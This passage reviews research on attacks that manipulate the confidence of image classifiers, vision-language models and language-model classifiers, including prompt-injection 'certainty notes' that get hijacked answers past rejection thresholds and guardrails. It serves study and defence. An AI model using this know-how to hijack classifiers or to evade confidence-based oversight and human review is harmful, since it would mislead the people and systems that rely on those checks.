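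Liang and his co-authors tested only digital patches designed to hide a person. They did not test printed patches photographed with a camera, or attackers who lack access to the detector's parameters.

### Keeping the answer and changing its confidence

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) introduced an attack on image classifiers that never changes the predicted class. It lowers confidence in correct predictions and raises it in incorrect ones, so the attacker needs to know which predictions are correct.

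Suppose a classifier gets eight of ten images right with a confidence of 0.90 and two wrong with a confidence of 0.60. A threshold of 0.80 accepts the eight correct answers and rejects both mistakes. An attack then lowers the confidence on the eight to 0.70 and raises it on the two to 0.95. The classifier is still right on eight of ten images, but the threshold now accepts only the two mistakes. A standard attack test would record no successes, because it starts with correctly classified images and the classifier still gets all of these right.

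Galil and El-Yaniv report that very small changes to the input images were enough to make ImageNet classifiers more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. The attack worked on softmax confidence, on deep ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, and on MC-Dropout, which averages repeated runs of one network with different units switched off at random. It also worked on SelectiveNet, a network with a separate output trained to accept or refuse an input.

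*Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) compares four attacks of this kind. The first lowers confidence on every image, and the second raises it. The third lowers confidence on right answers and raises it on wrong ones, as Galil and El-Yaniv's attack does. The fourth moves each confidence towards a random value. To lower confidence, an attack narrows the gap between the scores of the top two classes without changing which class ranks first.

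They measured the damage with the expected calibration error. This metric groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps. The results below are for ResNet-50 classifiers. Accuracy stayed at 88.1% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and at 97.2% on German traffic signs.

| Attack | CIFAR-100, mean confidence | CIFAR-100, calibration error | Traffic signs, mean confidence | Traffic signs, calibration error |
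|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.916 | 0.052 | 0.980 | 0.019 |
| Lower all | 0.465 | 0.540 | 0.591 | 0.396 |
| Raise all | 0.996 | 0.124 | 0.998 | 0.029 |
| Lower right answers, raise wrong ones | 0.502 | 0.606 | 0.597 | 0.419 |
| Random | 0.514 | 0.558 | 0.599 | 0.399 |

Given these averages, a threshold of 0.90 would reject at most 20% of the traffic signs before the attack, since a larger share would put the mean confidence below 0.98. After the attack that lowers all confidences, it would reject at least 34%. The attack doesn't change the predicted classes, so the additional rejections are of signs that the classifier still classifies as well as before.

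Raising all confidences hardly affects the calibration error of an accurate classifier, so Obadinma et al. consider this attack less harmful. But it can make a rejection threshold much less effective. With a mean confidence of 0.996 on CIFAR-100, a threshold of 0.90 could reject at most about 4% of the images, while the classifier gets about 12% wrong, so most of its mistakes would be accepted.

The results in the table come from an attacker who can see only the classifier's outputs. The attack tries random changes to the image and keeps those that move the confidence in the desired direction. Lowering confidence took a median of 43 queries per image on CIFAR-100 and 103 on traffic signs. Obadinma and colleagues also ran versions that use the network's gradients.

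Lowering confidence was easier than raising it. For CIFAR-100 images that started near 0.90, a drop of ten percentage points took a median of about 6 queries and a rise of ten points took 31. Saturation probably explains much of the difference. With two classes, lowering confidence from 0.90 to 0.80 reduces the gap between the logits by 0.8, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 requires increasing the gap by 2.4. An attacker who wants inputs rejected therefore has an easier task than one who wants existing mistakes accepted.

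### Defences that repair calibration

Obadinma and colleagues tested several defences against the attack that lowers confidence in right answers and raises it in wrong ones. On the CIFAR-100 network, temperature scaling improved calibration before the attack but left a calibration error of 0.643 after it. Adversarial training reduced the error to 0.431, and adversarial training on images from the confidence attacks themselves did worse, at 0.504. Three of the most robust CIFAR-100 classifiers then available had errors of only 0.21 to 0.25 after the attack, but they were poorly calibrated even on clean images and classified only 62% to 69% of those images correctly.

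The best result on this network, 0.218, came from compression scaling, which Obadinma and his co-authors proposed. It moves low confidences into a higher and narrower range, on the assumption that an accurate classifier should usually be confident. If the attack has lowered the confidence in a correct answer to 0.50, the method might raise it to 0.85.

This can make average confidence match accuracy again without making a rejection threshold any more useful. If the method keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, a threshold reset to match the new values accepts exactly the same images as before, as in the earlier example of halving all the logits. Calibration error does not measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so a defence against these attacks also needs a test that does.

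The attacks also have limits. When a ResNet-50 was given images altered to lower a transformer's confidence, its mean confidence fell from 0.916 to between 0.73 and 0.78, a much smaller drop than a direct attack caused. Obadinma and colleagues note that their strongest attack did not reach the theoretical maximum calibration error in the number of steps they allowed. For a classifier with accuracy $q$ and $K$ classes, that maximum is $1-q/K$, which would require full confidence in every wrong answer and equal probabilities for all classes on every right one. On CIFAR-100 the maximum would be 0.99, compared with the 0.606 they measured.

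### Vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about an image in words, so an attack that leaves its answer unchanged has to preserve every word. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* tested whether this is possible when each pixel can change by at most 8/255. The attacker could use the model's gradients but could alter only the image. After each attack, the researchers reran the model and accepted the altered image only if the answer was identical.

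They tested four models on three sets of questions, with 1,000 questions for each pairing of model and set. Half of the answers were right and half wrong. They attacked seven confidence measures, including probes, which are small networks that estimate confidence from the model's internal activations, and the probability of the answer's words. AUROC here measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

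Without an attack, the median AUROC across the seven measures was between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the combination of model and questions. When the attacker knew which answers were right, it fell to 0.09 or less in all twelve combinations. A real attacker may not know this, so the researchers also tested one who lowered high confidences and raised low ones. They could test this fairly on only two of the measures, where the median AUROC fell to between 0.29 and 0.44. This was a much smaller drop, but confidence was still worse than chance at ranking the answers.

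The attack raised the area under the risk-coverage curve from 0.30 to 0.80 on average. When half of the answers are wrong, the area is 0.15 if confidence ranks every right answer first, 0.5 if confidence is random, and 0.85 if it ranks every wrong answer first. The attack therefore came close to ranking every wrong answer first. When the researchers aimed the attack at a gate with a fixed threshold and adjusted for how often each model is normally wrong, the accepted answers in all twelve combinations were less accurate than the model's answers with no gate.

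Adversarial training of the probes did not solve the problem. In one combination, the version with the lightest training had an AUROC of 0.865 on clean images and 0.061 under attack. Stronger training raised the AUROC under attack to 0.385 but lowered it to 0.629 on clean images. The researchers changed only the probes, so retraining the whole underlying model might work better.

They also gave the image, question and answer to a second model, which judged whether the answer was right. The protection depended on the attacker's access to this second model:

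| Attacker's access to the second model | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.655 |
| None, only the first model attacked | 0.571 |
| Its accept or reject decisions | 0.601 |
| Its confidence scores | 0.480 |
| Its gradients | 0.287 |

A separate check is useful if the attacker cannot access it, but publishing this one's confidence scores gave the attacker enough information to remove that benefit. The check was only moderately accurate to begin with.

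The researchers also note that the attack needs gradients from the model that answers the question and a separate search for each image, and that the altered images do not transfer well to other models. Some of the changes are visible on close inspection. JPEG compression reduced the range over which the attacker could move the confidence by a quarter to two thirds. With long answers, the probes on two of the four models kept an AUROC of about 0.6 under attack, and the researchers could not identify why. They did not test methods that compare several answers to the same question.

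### Whether confidence reveals tampering

Detectors designed for ordinary adversarial examples can also miss changes in confidence. Obadinma and colleagues tested three of them on CIFAR-100, using AUROC to measure how well each one separated attacked images from clean ones.

| Detector | Ordinary attack | Confidence lowered | Confidence raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 90.1% | 54.2% | 63.9% |
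| Mahalanobis distance | 99.8% | 90.2% | 78.1% |
| SpectralDefense | 100% | 70.5% | 52.3% |

All these attacks used only the classifier's outputs. Attacks that used gradients were often easier to detect, and on traffic signs SpectralDefense still had an AUROC of at least 94.8%. Tampering with confidence is therefore not always hard to detect, but a detector's results on ordinary attacks do not show how well it will detect this tampering.

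The confidence value cannot show whether an attack took place either. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) points out that the random attack is less effective than the one that reverses right and wrong answers, but harder to notice because it produces a more natural spread of confidences. An image with a confidence of 0.60 may be a blurred traffic sign that nobody has altered, or a clear one that an attacker wants refused. One with a confidence of 0.99 may be an easy photograph, or a mistake that an attacker has made look certain.

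## Confidence checks on language-model classifiers

By October 2026, TypeSafe AI, OpenAI and Microsoft offered language models that choose from a fixed list of answers instead of writing free text, and return a probability for each answer. The highest probability serves as the model's confidence, and a program can send low-confidence cases to a person.

Attacks on language-model classifiers change text rather than image pixels. In prompt injection, an attacker puts text into material the model will read, such as a web page or news article, to make the model follow that text instead of doing the user's task. This can work because the model receives its instructions and the outside material as one stream of text and cannot reliably distinguish them.

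The fixed list of allowed answers stops the model from returning anything else, but an attacker only needs to move the model from one allowed answer to another. Birur and colleagues tested seven of these models with single-sentence attacks. Attacks that presented the decision as already made succeeded up to 57 times as often as direct commands, so testing only direct commands can make a model look much safer than it is.

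### Ranking hijacked answers and stopping them

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranked but Not Stopped*, tested whether low confidence reveals prompt injection. Five systems sorted articles from AG News, a standard collection, into world news, sports, business, and science or technology. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna and the much smaller open-bosun are built for this kind of decision. Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash are general language models that answered with an option letter, and that letter's probability served as the confidence. The fifth, an NLI encoder, is an older type of text classifier that scores how well each possible answer follows from the article.

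For each of 200 articles, the researchers picked a wrong topic at random as the attacker's target. They injected one of five kinds of text in one of three positions. An attack counted as successful if the system chose the target after the attack but not before it. Between 15% and 54% of attempts succeeded, depending on the system.

Hijacked answers usually had lower confidence than clean answers to the same articles. The AUROC was 0.90 for gpt-6-luna and the NLI encoder, 0.87 for Kimi-K3 and 0.86 for Qwen3.8-Flash. Only open-bosun, at 0.55, was close to chance.

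Yao and colleagues then set a rejection threshold for each system on 100 separate clean articles, so that at most 5% of the clean answers would raise an alarm. They tested it on 200 new articles with several injected texts. The plain note presents the attacker's topic as already settled. The certainty note adds one sentence that calls the topic certain and asks for full probability. These are the results for the three models that the researchers reached through a provider's API:

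| Model | Injected text | Answers hijacked | Hijacked answers that passed | Attack success | Median confidence when hijacked | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | Plain note | 60% | 67% | 40% | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| gpt-6-luna | Certainty note | 99% | 99% | 98% | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Kimi-K3 | Plain note | 27% | 51% | 14% | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Kimi-K3 | Certainty note | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.99 | 0.78 |
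| Qwen3.8-Flash | Plain note | 21% | 70% | 14% | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | Certainty note | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.99 | 0.70 |

The threshold stopped fewer than half of the hijacks caused by the plain note on every model, and almost none of those caused by the certainty note. But even with the certainty note, the model was less confident in a random hijacked answer than in a random clean one at least 70% of the time.

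These results are compatible because the AUROC and the threshold depend on different clean answers. On these models, most clean answers have a confidence near 1, so a hijacked answer at 0.85 ranks below most of them. But the threshold depends only on the least confident 5% of clean answers. In this test it was between 0.62 and 0.70, so the hijacked answer passes.

In an invented example, 80 of 100 clean answers have a confidence of 1.00, 15 have 0.75 and 5 have 0.60. A threshold of 0.70 rejects 5% of them. Of 100 hijacked answers, 40 have a confidence of 0.55 and 60 have 0.85, so the threshold misses 60%. The 40 rank below every clean answer and the 60 rank below four fifths of them, which gives an AUROC of

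$$0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.88$$

If the attacker raises all 100 hijacked answers to 0.98, the threshold misses every one, but the AUROC is still 0.80. A threshold of 0.99 would stop them all but would also reject 20% of the clean answers. In the extreme case, a check with an AUROC of 0.95 can miss every hijacked answer at a 5% alarm rate. This happens when every hijacked answer is more confident than the lowest 5% of clean answers and less confident than the other 95%.

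The hijacked articles might also differ from the ones used to set the threshold. To check this, Yao and colleagues set the threshold using the clean versions of the hijacked articles instead. The new threshold still missed 36% to 98% of hijacks by the plain note and 84% to 100% of those by the certainty note.

### Confidence that an attacker can request

The researchers tried several versions of the certainty note's added sentence to see which part of the note mattered. The share of hijacked answers that passed rose to between 67% and 92% when the sentence only called the topic certain, and to between 80% and 92% when it asked for a confident answer without calling the topic certain.

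The models' probabilities also changed with the value requested in the note. On gpt-6-luna, the attack worked at every requested value for 83 of the articles. For those articles, the median probability of the attacker's topic was 0.72 when the requested value was 0.5, and 0.98 when it was 1.0. Kimi-K3 showed the same pattern on 16 articles and Qwen3.8-Flash on 39. But the note did not completely control the probability. When it contained the right topic and a requested value of 0.5, the models still gave that topic a mean probability of at least 0.957.

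An attacker who can see the returned probabilities can search for better wording. Yao and colleagues searched among 840 combinations of handwritten parts, but the search added little on the three API models because the certainty note already worked almost every time. The search helped more on open-bosun, where hijacked answers had a median confidence of 0.98, compared with 0.91 for clean answers. The AUROC there dropped to 0.20, so a stricter threshold would mostly reject clean answers.

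Comparing two answers can reveal an attack only if the attack changes just one of them, and this attack almost always changed both. When the researchers gave the article with the certainty note to another of the API models, it chose the same wrong topic in at least 99% of the hijacked cases. The original model also chose the attacker's topic every time they reworded the question.

### A stricter threshold on poisoned web pages

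In *Too Fast to Doubt?*, Li and colleagues gave decision models 1,440 invented web tasks. Each page showed figures and a set of buttons, and the model had to click the button with the right result. Two poisoned versions of each page differed from the clean one only in an outside comment. One comment stated a false result. The other gave a false meaning for the figures or symbols, so that correct arithmetic led to a wrong answer.

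The table shows what happened with Jev 1.13, a model that TypeSafe AI trained to give calibrated probabilities.

| Page | Threshold | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 1,365 | 75 | 5.21% |
| Clean | 0.80 | 1,242 | 9 | 0.72% |
| Clean | 0.95 | 1,089 | 2 | 0.18% |
| False result | None | 530 | 910 | 63.19% |
| False result | 0.80 | 228 | 696 | 75.32% |
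| False result | 0.95 | 20 | 464 | 95.87% |
| False meaning | None | 527 | 913 | 63.40% |
| False meaning | 0.80 | 114 | 586 | 83.71% |
| False meaning | 0.95 | 33 | 317 | 90.57% |

The threshold worked as intended on clean pages. On pages with a false result, raising it from 0.80 to 0.95 removed a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. The same happened on pages with a false meaning, where accepted right answers fell by 71% and accepted wrong ones by 46%.

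The stricter threshold rejected many right answers because the attack had lowered the model's confidence in them too. In 98.6% of the tasks that Jev 1.13 got right on the clean page, the false result lowered the probability of the right answer, often without changing the model's choice.

This resembles the fall in the confidence ratio when rejection becomes stricter. In both cases fewer attacks succeed, but a measure of the accepted answers looks worse because the threshold has changed which answers are accepted. However, the wrong share depends on how many answers pass, while the ratio does not. At a threshold of 0.95 the ratio has to be close to 1, whatever the attack does. Nothing forces the wrong share towards 96%, and on clean pages it was 0.18% at the same threshold. A high wrong share also matters in practice, because a program that acts on an accepted answer from one of these poisoned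 pages will nearly always do the wrong thing.

These percentages are for a set of pages that are all poisoned. When clean pages are mixed in, the stricter threshold can still reduce the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If 1% of pages are poisoned, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 lowers that share from about 1.3% to 0.6%. On these figures, the stricter threshold increases the share only when more than about two thirds of the pages are poisoned.

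The confidence ratio can also fall for the opposite reason, as it did in Yao and colleagues' test, where the attack became stronger while the threshold stayed the same. Clean answers from the three API models had a median confidence of at least 0.997 in a related run, so dividing 1 by the median for hijacked answers approximates the ratio. The ratio fell from roughly 1.27 to 1.47 with the plain note to 1.01 to 1.04 with the certainty note, while attack success rose from between 14% and 40% to nearly 100%.

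The usefulness of a threshold can vary widely, as results for the other decision models show. Li and colleagues looked at tasks that each model answered correctly on the clean page but incorrectly under attack. A threshold of 0.80 would have stopped 84% of these errors for OpenAI's Luna Decisions when the comment gave a false meaning, but only 15% for Microsoft Decision-1 when it gave a false result.

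Brief reasoning helped more than a threshold in one small test. On 48 of the tasks, with an instruction to treat outside comments cautiously, Luna Decisions answered 38.54% of the poisoned pages correctly. GPT-6 Luna, a chat model built on the same base, reached 95.83% when it could reason briefly, using fewer than 30 tokens (short pieces of text) on average. The average response time rose from 0.29 to 1.94 seconds. Reasoning explains only part of the improvement, because the chat model reached 68.75% without it.

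### Confidence stated in words

A language model can also write its confidence as part of the answer, for example "B, 80%". This is useful when a provider does not reveal the underlying probabilities. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) tests how attacks affect these stated figures, mainly on Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, which are old models by 2026 standards.

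Attacks that ignored confidence made the models less accurate but lowered their stated confidence by at most 5%. Obadinma and Zhu describe this as robust confidence, but a rejection threshold is unlikely to detect a loss of accuracy when stated confidence barely changes.

They then designed attacks that lower the stated confidence. One group of attacks swaps words for synonyms or adds typos, and keeps the changes that reduce confidence. This worked on under 5% to 85% of questions, depending on the model, the questions and the method. Where it worked, confidence dropped by about 20 percentage points on average, enough to move an answer from 90% to 70%, below a threshold of 80%. Such an attack mainly causes refusals, which can overload the people who review them.

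The attacks also often changed the answers, partly because the models were generally unstable. On Llama-3-8B, adding words chosen to reduce confidence changed 56% of the answers that had been right, and adding random words changed 45%. The drop in confidence was much more specific to the attack, averaging 10.3 points for the chosen words and 0.3 for the random ones.

Obadinma and Zhu report that most defences they tried were ineffective or made matters worse. They did not try to raise the stated confidence of wrong answers, so their results do not show how easily an attacker could get wrong answers past a threshold. Yao and colleagues cite a related case from the security company HiddenLayer, in which injected text made a model that screens for attacks state a confidence too low to flag them.

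### Repeated and conflicting results

The 2026 studies are preprints, and most of their exact figures come from a single team. Yao and colleagues repeated parts of their own test. Across four runs on the three API models, the threshold missed 42% to 76% of the plain note's hijacks. In the two runs that used the certainty note, it missed 92% to 100%. Some of the runs shared articles, so they were not fully independent. The plain note's figures are also imprecise, partly because each threshold depends on a handful of clean answers. Across the individual models, the uncertainty intervals for these figures span 21% to 100%.

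The ranking result only partly held on other tasks. When the systems sorted encyclopedia entries into four easily distinguished categories, ranking answers by confidence picked out the hijacked ones better than chance for all five systems. On a harder task with questions from Yahoo Answers, it clearly did so for only two. Yao and colleagues tested the threshold only on AG News.

Other teams have also found that many successful attacks pass a confidence threshold. Yao and colleagues report that in *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a program acted only on answers with a confidence of at least 0.8. The test used questions that a commercial model had answered correctly and confidently before the attack, and 13.8% of the attacked requests still led to a wrong automatic action. This supports the general finding but does not replicate the 51% to 70% range, since the tasks, attacks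 and denominators differ. Attack success rates for these models vary between studies, from 1.8% to 73% in the work that Birur and colleagues cite.

The studies disagree on whether answers changed by an attack have lower confidence than the originals. *One Word Opens the Gate* (Azizi, Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) tested decision models used as guardrails, which decide whether to allow or block a request. Across 1,410 decisions that an attack reversed, confidence was about 0.65 both before and after the attack (0.149 and 0.151 from a 50–50 split), so the confidence ratio would be close to 1 even without a threshold. Yao and colleagues found something similar on open-bosun, but on their other four systems the reversed answers had clearly lower confidence than the originals.

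Attacks did not noticeably lower the guardrails' confidence, so human review of doubtful cases helped very little. Sending the least certain 10% of traffic to a person reduced the share of attacks that got through from 60% to 54%. Reviewing 46% of traffic still let 25% of attacks through, although the same number of reviews could have caught every attack if they had covered the right cases. The guardrails' confidence on the original input helped predict which decisions an attack would reverse, but a defender sees only the attacked version.
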